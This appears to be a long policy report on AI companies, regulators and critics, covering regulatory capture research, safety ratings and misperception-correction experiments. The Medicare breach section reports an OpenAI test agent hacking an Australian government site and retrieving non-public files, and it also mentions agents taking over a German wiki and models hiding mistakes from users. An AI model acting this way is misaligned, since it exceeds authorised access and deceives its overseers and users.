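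In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that Anthropic frightened people to win rules that would hurt its competitors. Reed Albergotti, the technology editor of Semafor, disagreed. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025), he wrote that Clark and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "aren't faking it" and that the two sides really disagreed about the technology. Sacks expected gradual progress in a competitive market, while Clark thought that AI might learn to improve itself.

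By August 2026 Sacks was attacking a proposal for a body that would test and approve models before release. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted that the delays would let China win.

His charge of regulatory capture is more plausible for this proposal than for disclosure laws. Waiting months for approval would hurt every developer, but a rich company could survive the wait more easily than a start-up. The RAISE Act, by contrast, exempted companies with less than $100 million in revenue, so it would have done little to keep small competitors out.

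Anthropic asked for stricter rules after these attacks. In 2025 it had sought transparency, but in June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory testing for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. In *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Axios predicted that critics would again accuse him of trying to lock in Anthropic's dominance, or of using frightening scenarios as marketing.

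This may be a case of someone becoming more stubborn after feeling misjudged. Because the critic opposed regulation, being stubborn meant asking for more of it. If insults do harden a company's position, their effect on safety rules depends on whether they come from supporters or opponents of regulation. Amodei said he went further because AI was advancing too fast for transparency alone to be enough, which could explain the change without any resentment.

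The quarrel did not stop Anthropic from cooperating with the administration. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the company signed the White House accord in September 2026 with Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia.

The accord also treated the companies with respect. Trump hosted the executives at the White House and called the agreement "almost like a constitution". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Companies that had disagreed about regulation all signed. But the accord has no legal force, so they would probably have signed it whether they cared about respect or about cost. If its measures become law, which the accord leaves open, the signatories' reaction will be better evidence of which they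 care about.

### How companies influence officials

Research on regulatory capture shows more about how companies influence rules than about why they do. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 experts on American AI policy from universities, government and civil society. It defines capture as an outcome against the public interest that industry brought about by influencing policymakers, so lobbying for a law that serves the public doesn't count as capture.

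Wei and colleagues identified 15 ways in which companies influence policy. The experts they interviewed most often mentioned agenda-setting, which means steering officials towards some problems and away from others. It came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Direct advocacy such as lobbying came up in 13, influence over academics in 10, and control of information that officials need in 9. The researchers also cite a count showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI rose by 120 percent between 2022 and 2023. Industry organisations had hired 85 percent of them.

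The experts worried mainly about missing, weak or badly balanced rules. Sacks feared the opposite, that large companies would ask for strict rules to burden small ones. Wei and colleagues count both as regulatory capture, but they doubt the sincerity of some companies and investors, including Andreessen, who accuse others of it.

This research also covers shared identity, which has a different effect from hurt pride. Officials may be more easily persuaded by people they see as part of their own group, know socially, or consider their superiors. A regulator who studied computer science with OpenAI's engineers might trust their view of a testing rule too readily. Wei and colleagues call this cultural capture, and it was not among the four kinds of influence the experts mentioned most.

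Better relations between officials and AI developers might not lead to better rules, because of the risk of cultural capture. If officials came to see developers as people like themselves, the developers might feel less insulted and resist less, but the officials might also demand less of them. Easier agreement could therefore come from mutual understanding or from weaker demands.

Seventeen interviews can reveal kinds of influence that a researcher might have missed, but they can't show how common each one is. The experts also came from outside the companies, so they could describe what lobbyists did but could only guess whether executives felt misjudged.

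In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) used news coverage instead. They identified 27 patterns of capture from earlier research and media reports, then looked for them in 100 articles about the final negotiations over the European Union's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, all between 2023 and 2025. They found 249 examples. Among the most common were claims that regulation stifles innovation or is just red tape, and cases in which companies broke or contentiously interpreted laws on matters such as copyright and privacy.

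Complaints about red tape are complaints about cost, so this finding fits the self-interest explanation. But a company that felt insulted would probably make the same complaints, because they sound more respectable than "you have been unfair to us". The researchers were also looking for regulatory capture, and used articles about moments when governments were negotiating over AI. They counted the tactics journalists reported, which can't show how much any of those tactics changed the law.

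Birhane and colleagues say that AI companies have retaliated against whistleblowers, researchers and lawmakers. This looks personal, but it can also be calculated, as a warning to other potential critics.

### Does hostile talk create opponents?

Some people who worry about AI think their own side has made the conflict worse. In March 2026, the mathematician and AI researcher Andrew Critch published an essay about this, *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety*, on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. Critch (2026) distinguishes enmity from ordinary conflict, in which the two parties may still be looking for a deal that suits both. Enemies have stopped looking because each expects the other to try to destroy it.

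Critch argues that people can create enmity by talking about it. If a well-known activist announces that AI executives and politicians hate each other, both groups become a little more likely to believe it. Each then has less reason to look for a compromise, and the claim becomes truer. This can happen even if the activist is sincere. A widely read post addressed to one of the leaders could do much more harm than a remark to one uninvolved colleague.

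Critch worried mainly about conflict that might end in catastrophe, but the same reasoning applies to a safety bill. An executive who thinks the bill's supporters want to destroy her company won't offer amendments, because she expects them to ask for more whatever she concedes. However, Critch gives no measurements and grants that the benefits of speaking openly might outweigh this harm.

Some readers objected that hostility can be one-sided. If a company is already endangering people, warning those people may protect them, and staying polite would only help the company. Others suggested criticising what developers do without calling them evil by nature, which would still warn people and leave the developers room to change.

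Two months later, commenters had a related argument under *Reflections on Anthropic and EA* (abrahamrowe, 2026), an essay about money and power in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. Many of the movement's members work on AI safety. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that safety advocates had probably made their own enemies by trying so hard to gain influence.

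Shah pointed to two things that commercial interest alone doesn't seem to explain. Industry groups attack effective altruists more than they attack people who campaign on AI ethics issues such as algorithmic discrimination. And SB 1047, a 2024 California AI safety bill, caused an uproar, while much more burdensome AI bills received little attention.

Another commenter, Mike Levine, replied that the opposition already existed, because companies wanted to protect their profits and some people in the industry disliked any oversight. He said the advocates' pursuit of influence had only given these opponents a reason to organise. He added that blaming advocates for starting the conflict treats an unregulated industry as the natural state of things.

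A commenter called Linch took a middle position, arguing that the movement's past behaviour made it an easier target but didn't create its opponents' aims. Leading the Future's campaign against Bores illustrates this. The network opposed him because of his law, but one of its ads tied him to Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted cryptocurrency executive who had once supported effective altruist groups. According to Popular Information, the claim was inaccurate, but the attack would have made little sense without the old scandal.

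Levine's and Linch's replies are more convincing than Shah's argument. Surveys conducted before the present dispute found that technology founders already disliked business regulation. SB 1047 also fits the earlier calculation, because a fairly mild bill that might pass can threaten a company more than a harsh one that won't. Effective altruists may likewise attract more attacks because legislators listen to them. Hostile talk could still have made some donors more generous or some executives less willing to negotiate, and the spending figures don't rule that out.

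### Companies that ask for limits

On 30 November 2026 Brockman and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human abilities. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each limit, and the limits would rise as safeguards improved. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

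Self-interest can lead a company to ask for regulation. OpenAI, which had paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, cited the competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards. Suppose two rival companies each earn 8 if both slow down and 4 if both race. If only one slows down, it earns 2 and the other earns 10. Each company earns more by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and earn 4. A rule that makes both slow down would double their earnings, so each would ask for the rule even while refusing to slow down alone.

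The rule has to bind both companies, though, and OpenAI's plan doesn't explain how it would. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, the plan relies on agreement between companies and gives governments no particular role. The plan doesn't specify who would check that companies complied, or what would happen if one didn't. OpenAI argues that a company which slows down alone can't tell whether the others are doing the same. That reasoning points towards outside inspection, which the plan leaves out.

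If OpenAI's leaders accept limits they wrote themselves but dislike being policed, the reason could be pride. It could also be cost, since an agreement without inspectors is easier to break. Congress could test this by turning OpenAI's own limits into law. The law would add little cost beyond the inspections for a company that already meant to respect those limits, so a determined fight would suggest that OpenAI either objected to being policed or had never meant to keep the agreement.

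Amodei's plan, published hours earlier, would put independent testing and the power to block unsafe models into law. It would also make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. OpenAI suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text, and Amodei welcomed this as a step towards a common measure. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* says that Amodei sees his proposals as a minimum and opposes a broad override of state laws.

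These proposals are evidence against the simplest version of the idea that AI companies resist rules because they feel misjudged. By November, the companies had been through months of criticism over hacking incidents, a well-publicised resignation and an election in which many candidates campaigned against them. If criticism only made companies more defiant, OpenAI and Anthropic should have been less willing to accept limits than a year earlier.

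But other things had changed besides the criticism. The incidents were evidence of danger, and they may have frightened the companies' leaders as well as the public. The election also made binding rules more likely. In *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*, do Rosario (2026) notes that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, first suggested the limits after the Democrats' victories, as Washington prepared for a new debate on regulation. A company that expects a law has good reason to offer a milder arrangement first. It might also offer limits out of pride, to prove its critics wrong.

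Anthropic's motives are just as hard to separate. When Amodei first called for a slowdown in September, the leaders of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported him, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Some observers thought his essay was marketing ahead of Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. In November, ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that an independent group invited by Anthropic had found the company developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. This behavior is consistent with both a sincere company afraid to slow down alone and one mainly trying to impress investors.

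## Which of these images are false?

The belief that AI companies put profit before safety is partly accurate about how they behave, but it fits some companies much better than others, and nobody can fully check their motives. Two common beliefs about critics of AI are less accurate. People who know little about AI don't seem to be more hostile to it, and its critics are not all alike. Whether a belief is false matters because accurate information can correct only false beliefs.

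### Measuring accuracy

Suppose the tenants in a city believe that landlords take 40 days to fix a broken boiler. To test this, a researcher needs a criterion, a measure of the truth that doesn't depend on anybody's opinion of landlords, such as the city's repair records. If the records show an average of 25 days, the tenants are 15 days too pessimistic. But some landlords may take two days and others 60, so a tenant who knows the exact average could still be badly wrong about her own landlord.

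The result also depends on the criterion, since landlords who fix boilers quickly may be slow to return deposits. "AI companies put profit before safety" is harder to test than a claim about how many days a repair takes, because it combines a claim about conduct with one about priorities. Researchers can use records to check conduct, such as whether companies keep their promises and report their accidents. Records give only partial evidence of what companies care about most, through the choices companies make when safety costs them money.

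### Promises to the White House

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The companies promised, for example, to look for dangerous flaws in their models, to report the models' limits, and to protect their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They searched each company's own publications, up to the end of 2024, for evidence that it had kept its promises.

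The average company had published evidence for 53 percent of the items, with a standard deviation of 19.5 points. Someone who believed that AI companies keep about half their promises would therefore be right on average, but would rate OpenAI 30 points too low and Apple 40 points too high. The average also depends on which firms count as AI companies. The 16 signatories include Salesforce and Adobe, which mainly sell other kinds of software. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta alone average 77 percent.

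A low score doesn't prove that a company broke a promise. The companies had mostly not promised to publish evidence, and some have good reason not to disclose how they guard their weights, an item on which 11 of the 16 scored zero. The scoring was also generous in places. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse.

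The pattern of the scores fits the suspicion about profit. All 16 companies had described what their models can do, which helps sell them. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their trust and safety teams real power, and only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared safety information with the government. However, some promises were so vague that the researchers had trouble deciding what would count as keeping them. The two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of the items.

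A yes-or-no scale also scores a half-kept promise as zero. The Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, audited technology firms' separate promises about AI and elections and allowed a verdict of "partially met". Adobe, which scored 37 percent in the White House audit, met four of the election promises, partly met three and missed one.

### Safety ratings

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) is the latest broad rating of the companies' conduct. Seven experts graded nine companies from A to F on matters such as risk assessment, governance and openness, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The table shows the results beside the White House audit and American voters' opinions from the Veleonis survey.

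| Company | Voters' opinion, May 2026 | White House promises with public evidence, end of 2024 | Safety index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Negative | 83% | 2nd, C |
| Anthropic | Negative | 80% | 1st, C+ |
| Google | Positive | 77% | 3rd, C |
| Microsoft | Positive | 73% | Not rated |
| Amazon | Positive | 67% | Not rated |
| Meta | Negative | 67% | 4th |
| Apple | Positive | 13% | Not rated |
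| xAI | Negative | Did not sign | 7th, F |

Voters seem to be poor judges of which companies are more careful. The four companies they liked had evidence for 58 percent of their promises on average, while the three signatories they disliked had evidence for 77 percent. Apple, which had signed only five months before the audit's cut-off, accounts for most of that gap, but the other three liked companies still average slightly less than the disliked ones. Voters also disliked both Anthropic, which is at the top of the safety index, and xAI, which is near the bottom. They may have been thinking about the companies' products rather than safety.

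The grades as a whole give the public's view more support. No company got above a C+, and none got above a C− for its plans to prevent a catastrophe. The reviewers also thought reassuring statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI didn't match their companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation.

There are reasons to be careful with these grades. The institute campaigns on AI risk, and one of the seven reviewers runs a group that advocates AI regulation. Individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the reviewers disagreed. Not answering the institute's survey may also have lowered some scores. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that the three companies that failed, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, were among the four that didn't answer. Mistral objected that the index doesn't suit companies that let anyone download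 their models.

Two newer ratings cover the safety of the models. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) measures how reliably a model refuses harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports large differences in how safely models behave when they act on their own, with downloadable models doing worst. These ratings are only indirect evidence about a company's conduct and priorities, because a company could train a well-behaved model and still hide its accidents.

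The best evidence about companies' priorities comes from choices in which safety conflicted with their commercial interests. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all once pledged to stop, alone if necessary, when their models came close to certain dangers. By the summer of 2026 all four had weakened or dropped those pledges, some by making a pause depend on what competitors do. We would expect this from companies that put profit first, but also from a company that sincerely believes, as Amodei has argued of Anthropic, that its withdrawal would leave the field to someone more reckless.

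Companies have sometimes given up money for safety, too. NDTV reports that in April 2026 Anthropic released its most powerful model, Mythos, only to a handful of trusted organisations because it was so good at finding security flaws. OpenAI's training pause in September is another example. A cynic could reply that restraint is just a way to make more money in the long run, since a disaster would be bad for business. But if every cautious act counts as disguised greed, no evidence could show that the belief is false.

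### The Medicare breach

How quickly a company admits an accident is a useful test because the admission usually hurts the company. In the best-documented case, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

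On 19 June 2026 OpenAI was testing an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent hacked into the website and retrieved files that weren't public. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after searching back through billions of test and training runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. It said it had found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records.

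The email came 83 days after the breach, but OpenAI apparently didn't know about the breach for the first 54 or so, which is a failure of monitoring. OpenAI took the other 29 days to tell Australia, and that delay is harder to excuse. OpenAI attributed it to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. California ordinarily allows 15 days. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was angry about the delay and about the inbox OpenAI chose. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports him saying that Sam Altman had conceded that the company's procedures "were not up to scratch here".

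The delay does not by itself show that OpenAI put its business first. OpenAI may have wanted to protect its reputation, but reporting can also be slow for more ordinary reasons. Services Australia, which has no profits to protect, took about a day and a half to notice the email, and nine days passed before the prime minister's office heard about the breach.

OpenAI's other disclosures that year are mixed evidence. It admitted some incidents only after outsiders had reported them, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a store of software packages. It also chose not to announce that its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki, arguing that this was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. But on 16 September it published six reports of its models misbehaving, including cases of models hiding mistakes from users, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose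 AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*.

OpenAI now aims to publish simple cases within six business days and slightly harder ones within 12. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* notes that complex cases have no fixed deadline. These cases include incidents that affect outsiders, so the policy would have set no deadline for the Medicare breach. Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI also reported incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, so OpenAI isn't unusually slow.

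Australia now plans to make reporting compulsory. The Romanian article *Inteligența artificială a accesat fără autorizație un sistem guvernamental* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both told the Australian parliament they support this. Their support counts against the idea that they simply want to hide accidents, although it may carry little risk for them, since companies that report on time can expect some protection from penalties.

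The record supports a milder belief than the popular one. AI companies keep their safety promises unevenly, weaken some of them under competitive pressure and tend to report accidents late. People who know the same facts could reasonably disagree about whether they do this out of greed, fear of rivals or disorganisation.

### Does the public fear AI because it doesn't understand it?

This belief is partly true. Most Americans do know little about AI policy, as Verasight's survey suggested. But the belief also holds that ignorance *causes* the fear. If so, the people who know least about AI should be the most reluctant to accept it.

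A study in the *Journal of Marketing*, led by Chiara Longoni of Bocconi University, found instead that people with lower AI literacy were more receptive to AI. *The AI Knowledge Paradox* (2025), a summary by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, quotes Longoni's explanation that such people "perceive AI as magical" and feel awe when it does things that seem to require a human being. The effect was strongest for tasks such as emotional support, where a machine seems most out of place. Someone who knows that a chatbot produces sympathetic replies by predicting words may find them less impressive.

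However, people who are receptive to AI may still fear it. A lonely man might be glad to talk to a chatbot every evening and still worry that AI will take his job. The study is therefore better evidence about who will use AI than about who wants it regulated. But it is consistent with Lundgren and Tallberg's finding that support for regulation rises with knowledge of AI, and with the Engagious focus groups, where learning about the hacking of Hugging Face horrified people.

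AI experts know the most about AI and expect far more good from it than the public does, but their knowledge may not be the cause of their optimism. They chose to work on AI, and many earn their living from it, so they may have been optimistic before they learned much about it. A fair test would teach a random half of a group how AI works and then compare the two halves' fears. It would also have to specify what they learn, because a lesson on how AI detects cancer and a lesson on how agents break into websites would both improve people's understanding but might affect their fears differently.

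Developers who wish the public understood AI better are partly responsible for the public's ignorance. Companies promised the White House, among other things, to support initiatives that help citizens understand what AI can do, what it can't do and how it affects them. Wang and colleagues found no public evidence that any of the 16 companies had kept this promise.

### Are the critics all of one kind?

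In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful models for six months. Many people who already criticised the industry attacked the letter. *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), an essay responding to the quarrel, describes two stereotypes that had formed among the critics and argues against both.

In the caricature, the "Ethics" camp cares about bias, inequality and the treatment of workers, sees these as social problems and thinks excitement about AI is overblown. The "Alignment" camp cares about human extinction, sees it as a technical problem and belongs to the effective altruism movement. Supposedly, Ethics people think Alignment people are elitists who distract regulators from present harm, and Alignment people think Ethics people dismiss the danger of uncontrollable AI without good arguments.

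The essay accepts that the two groups really do disagree, mainly about how likely humans are to lose control of AI. But people in both groups think technology companies usually fail to take responsibility seriously, and both worry about competitive pressure and weak accountability. Many critics fit neither description. For example, someone can expect AI to transform the economy soon and still think extinction very unlikely. The essay relies on argument and anecdote and omits some references to protect individuals, so readers can't check all of it.

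Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) provide better evidence in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. They collected 3,555 research papers, about half from the main AI ethics conferences and half from AI safety research, and used a language model to score how far each paper engages with the other field and how far it combines the two fields' concerns. Only 32 papers, about 1 percent, set out to discredit the other side. The share was 1.5 percent among ethics papers, about four times the share among safety papers. About 95 percent of all the papers barely engaged with the other field.

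The two groups mostly ignore each other, at least in print, so the picture of two camps at war is wrong. They also share several concerns, including opaque models, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance. Ignoring the other field doesn't necessarily show contempt, since a paper about a technical bug has no particular reason to discuss racial bias. But the study can't show how many kinds of critic there are, because the researchers sorted the papers into two groups before they began. People may also be much ruder on social media than in a conference paper.

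A developer might still think that pessimists have something in common, such as different values or a poor grasp of the facts. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tested where optimists' and pessimists' arguments about AI diverge. They used language models to extract 1,943 conclusions about AI, and the premises behind them, from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast between 2018 and March 2026. They then used the models to compare optimists with pessimists and look for root disagreements, meaning those that would remain even if the two speakers settled everything else.

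If disagreements arose at random, speakers would disagree about facts about as often as they mention facts. They don't:

| Type of premise | Extinction: share of premises | Extinction: share of root disagreements | Jobs: share of premises | Jobs: share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present facts | 39% | 19% | 34% | 8% |
| Forecasts | 11% | 26% | 19% | 48% |
| What causes what | 29% | 40% | 29% | 38% |
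| Values | 17% | 11% | 16% | 7% |

Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both think human extinction would be unacceptable, and they largely agree about what AI can do now. They disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and about whether people could recover from a serious failure. Values seemed to matter more in arguments about AI companions, where speakers disagreed about what counts as a real relationship, but that sample was too small to rule out chance.

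The pessimists also disagreed with one another about what would go wrong. Koçak and colleagues counted 32 different causal stories behind their fears of extinction, 13 behind those about jobs and 14 behind those about relationships. Only 12 speakers told the most common story about extinction, in which a superintelligent AI pursues goals that leave no room for people.

The study covers the reasons that one host's invited guests gave in public. It makes no claim about their motives, which may be different. Among such people, at least, a developer is unlikely to change a critic's mind by explaining how today's models work. They probably already agree about that, and are arguing about models that nobody has built yet.

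## Does correcting false images reduce resistance?

Correcting false beliefs about political opponents sometimes softens people's attitudes, but the effects are mostly small and often fade within weeks. Corrections have changed people's policy views and behavior even less. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that corrected people's image of AI companies, regulators or safety advocates and then measured their support for safety rules. The evidence comes mainly from American party politics and climate change, so applying it to AI is an argument by analogy.

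### Experiments on AI

Researchers have given people information about AI, but not about what AI companies are like. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, an experiment registered in June 2026, measures support for AI regulation. But its participants see videos and information about capital, and most of the other outcomes concern jobs, income and inequality.

Brookings' *Why people mistrust AI advancements* describes an experiment on a representative panel of American adults. The researchers randomly chose 744 people to read news excerpts about AI advances in language, medicine and personal relationships. Another 747 read about non-AI advances in the same fields. On language, for example, one group read about ChatGPT and the other about how babies learn to talk. People trusted the AI advances much less, especially in relationships, and the gap was smallest in medicine.

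People's understanding of the advance, their view of its usefulness to society and their feelings about it together explained about 90 percent of the gap in medicine, 64 percent in relationships and 46 percent in language. Fear mattered most for language, while in medicine people were mainly less excited about AI. What people already knew about AI or science made no difference to the results.

Brookings suggests that better communication about AI could build trust and reduce pressure for hasty or overly strict regulation, but the experiment didn't test this. The two groups rated different things, so the result shows that people trust ChatGPT less than research on babies, not that reading about AI changed anyone's mind. The experiment measured trust in the advances themselves, and someone can distrust a dating chatbot without having an opinion of the company behind it.

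Bad news about AI seems to change what people want from government. In experiments reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), participants who were told about deceptive uses of AI in political campaigns became more supportive of strict oversight of AI in elections, and even of stopping AI development.

Unfavourable messages may also affect people's broader views of AI more than favourable ones do. When Brodeur and colleagues gave people unfavourable messages about AI's effect on the environment, their expectations of what AI would do for humanity fell by about 10 points. Favourable messages had no clear effect on those expectations, though they were narrower, which could explain some of the difference. It hardly mattered whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message. A company that tries to repair its image with a few flattering facts may therefore improve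 people's opinion of one product and nothing else.

### Corrections between political parties

The best-known correction experiments are on American Democrats and Republicans. In *Correcting inaccurate metaperceptions reduces Americans’ support for partisan violence*, Mernyk, Pink and colleagues (2022) asked partisans how much they supported political violence and how much they thought the other party did. Their guesses about the other party were 245 to 442 percent too high. For example, a guess of 20 when the right answer is 5 is 300 percent too high.

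Mernyk and colleagues then showed a random group of participants the other party's real answers next to their own guesses. This reduced support for violence by 34 percent in one experiment and willingness to take part in it by 44 percent in a second. The people who had guessed worst changed most, as we would expect if the false belief was part of the cause. In the second experiment, the effect was still there a month later.

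These percentages look large partly because few partisans support violence. In a later survey, average support was 10.8 on a scale from 0 to 100, so a 34 percent cut would be less than 4 points. The researchers also didn't pay participants for accurate guesses, so some may have exaggerated to express dislike of the other party. The correction made people less willing to hurt their opponents, but it didn't make them like the other party more.

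*Correcting Exaggerated Meta-Perceptions Reduces American Legislators’ Support for Undemocratic Practices* (Druckman, Kang and colleagues, 2023) reports the most relevant of these experiments for lawmaking. In the summer of 2022, 531 state legislators guessed how an average voter would answer questions about dislike of the other party, the use of violence, and undemocratic practices such as refusing to accept a lost election. Some guessed about their own party's voters and others about the opposing party's. Some in each group then saw the voters' real answers before answering the questions themselves.

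The legislators overestimated the other party's support for undemocratic practices by more than 20 points out of 100. Learning the truth lowered their own support for such practices from 11.3 points to 7.8. It also lowered their dislike of the other party from 64.4 to 59.6, although that change narrowly missed the usual 5 percent cut-off for statistical significance. When the researchers weighted the sample to resemble all state legislators, both effects missed the cut-off, and support for violence didn't change. Only 7.8 percent of the legislators they contacted took part, and they did no later survey to check whether the effects lasted.

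The question about dislike is closest to the claim about AI companies, because the legislators had to guess how the other side felt about people like them. For the questions about violence and elections, they had to guess what the other side would support. Researchers often call both kinds of belief meta-perceptions, but a company could misjudge which laws the public wants and still know how much the public dislikes it.

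*Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*, by Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues, is the largest test of this kind. The researchers collected 252 ideas for short treatments from academics and campaigners, chose 25, and tested them at the same time on 32,059 Democrats and Republicans. Some treatments corrected false beliefs, while others used videos, games or meditation.

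| Attitude (0 to 100) | Average without treatment | Treatments that reduced it, out of 25 | Largest reduction | Share of the effect left after two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike of the other party | 68.1 | 23 | 10.5 points | 32% |
| Support for undemocratic practices | 26.5 | 6 | 5.8 points | 7% |
| Support for partisan violence | 10.8 | 5 | 2.8 points | 53% |

A video of people with opposing politics getting on well reduced dislike the most. Telling people how much the parties agree on policy reduced it by only about 3 points. Corrections worked better on the other two attitudes. The 5.8-point reduction came from telling partisans how few of their opponents support undemocratic actions. The 2.8-point reduction came from a video in which partisans learn that the other side is less extreme than they thought and dehumanises them less than they thought.

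How much a treatment reduced dislike of opponents was a poor guide to how much it reduced support for undemocratic practices or violence. Across the 25 treatments, the effect on dislike had a correlation of 0.25 with the effect on support for undemocratic practices and −0.02 with the effect on support for violence. Academics who study polarisation had predicted 0.46 for both. One text, which argued that most Americans are tired of political conflict, reduced dislike by 10.2 points but increased support for undemocratic practices.

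This is a problem for the claim about AI, which depends on executives resisting rules less when they feel warmer towards the critics who want them. More encouragingly, treatments in the megastudy that reduced dislike also tended to reduce opposition to working with the other party, and an executive who is willing to meet with a senator might at least negotiate over a bill.

In most of these experiments nobody disputed the correction. In *Correcting misperceptions of the other political party does not robustly reduce support*, Druckman (2023) found that corrections had no effect when participants also saw competing information. Druckman points out that in a democracy somebody will usually question a correction or offer evidence against it. If OpenAI's staff read a poll showing that the public dislikes them less than they feared, they will probably also read a speech that week in which a senator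 calls their industry reckless.

Dias, Aarslew and colleagues (2024) are more sceptical still in *Correcting misperceptions of partisan opponents is not effective at treating democratic ills*. They surveyed 9,810 people repeatedly and found that perceptions of the other party varied a great deal between surveys. They concluded that people hold these perceptions too weakly for them to be an important cause of hostility, and that for many people ordinary variation over a month would be much larger than the effect of a correction. They also reviewed 67 statistical tests from 12 earlier studies and judged the evidence for corrections weak. In their own experiments, with 2,846 people, changing beliefs about who the other party's members are and what they want had no consistent effect on dislike, support for violence or support for undemocratic practices.

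*Partisan animosity through the lens of blame* reports that an earlier experiment by Ahler and Sood reduced hostility by correcting stereotypes about who belongs to each party. Those stereotypes can be far off; in one survey, people guessed that 38 percent of Republicans earned more than $250,000 a year, when about 2 percent did.

The conflicting results are easier to understand if corrections usually have a small effect. The best correction in the megastudy reduced support for undemocratic practices by about a quarter of a standard deviation. An effect of that size will show up in some experiments but not others, especially if it starts to fade within days.

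### Corrections about climate change

None of the party experiments above measured support for an ordinary law, such as a tax or a safety standard. Climate experiments do, and as with AI regulation, most people already favour many of the policies. The false belief in these studies is about how many other people support them.

Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022), in *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, compared 6,119 Americans' guesses about public support for four major climate policies with national polls. Between 66 and 80 percent of Americans supported each policy, but the average guesses were between 37 and 43 percent. Even people with doctorates guessed 27 points too low. The study didn't test the effect of correcting these guesses.

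Americans may similarly misjudge public support for AI safety rules, although nobody seems to have surveyed them about it. When people estimate what a large group thinks, their guesses tend towards the middle. Milligan (2026) reports in *Correcting climate 'misperceptions' may not boost climate action* that Kevin Tiede and his colleagues found this in Germany and the United States, where participants underestimated support for popular climate policies and overestimated support for unpopular ones. Someone who follows no AI news might therefore guess that 60 percent of Americans want independent safety standards, when Quinnipiac found that 86 percent do.

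The same habit could explain part of the exaggeration between parties. Hardly any partisans support violence, so a guess that drifts towards the middle will be much too high even if the guesser has no hostile stereotype. But the habit can't explain all of the American climate results, in which true support for a carbon tax was 67 percent and the average guess was 37 percent. Drifting towards the middle wouldn't bring the average guess below 50 percent.

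In *Information on public opinion has lasting effects on second-order climate beliefs*, Barnfield, Szewach and colleagues tested a correction on 2,801 Germans in 2021. Half of them saw a page of poll results showing strong public support for climate action. Two weeks later, their estimates of public support for most of the measures were still 2 to 3 points higher than those of the other half. Among the third who had started with the lowest estimates for a carbon tax, the difference was about 8 points. But the correction had no measurable effect on participants' own policy views, or on intentions such as flying less, even immediately after they saw the page. It did initially make them think parliament was more likely to pass some climate laws, but this effect was gone two weeks later.

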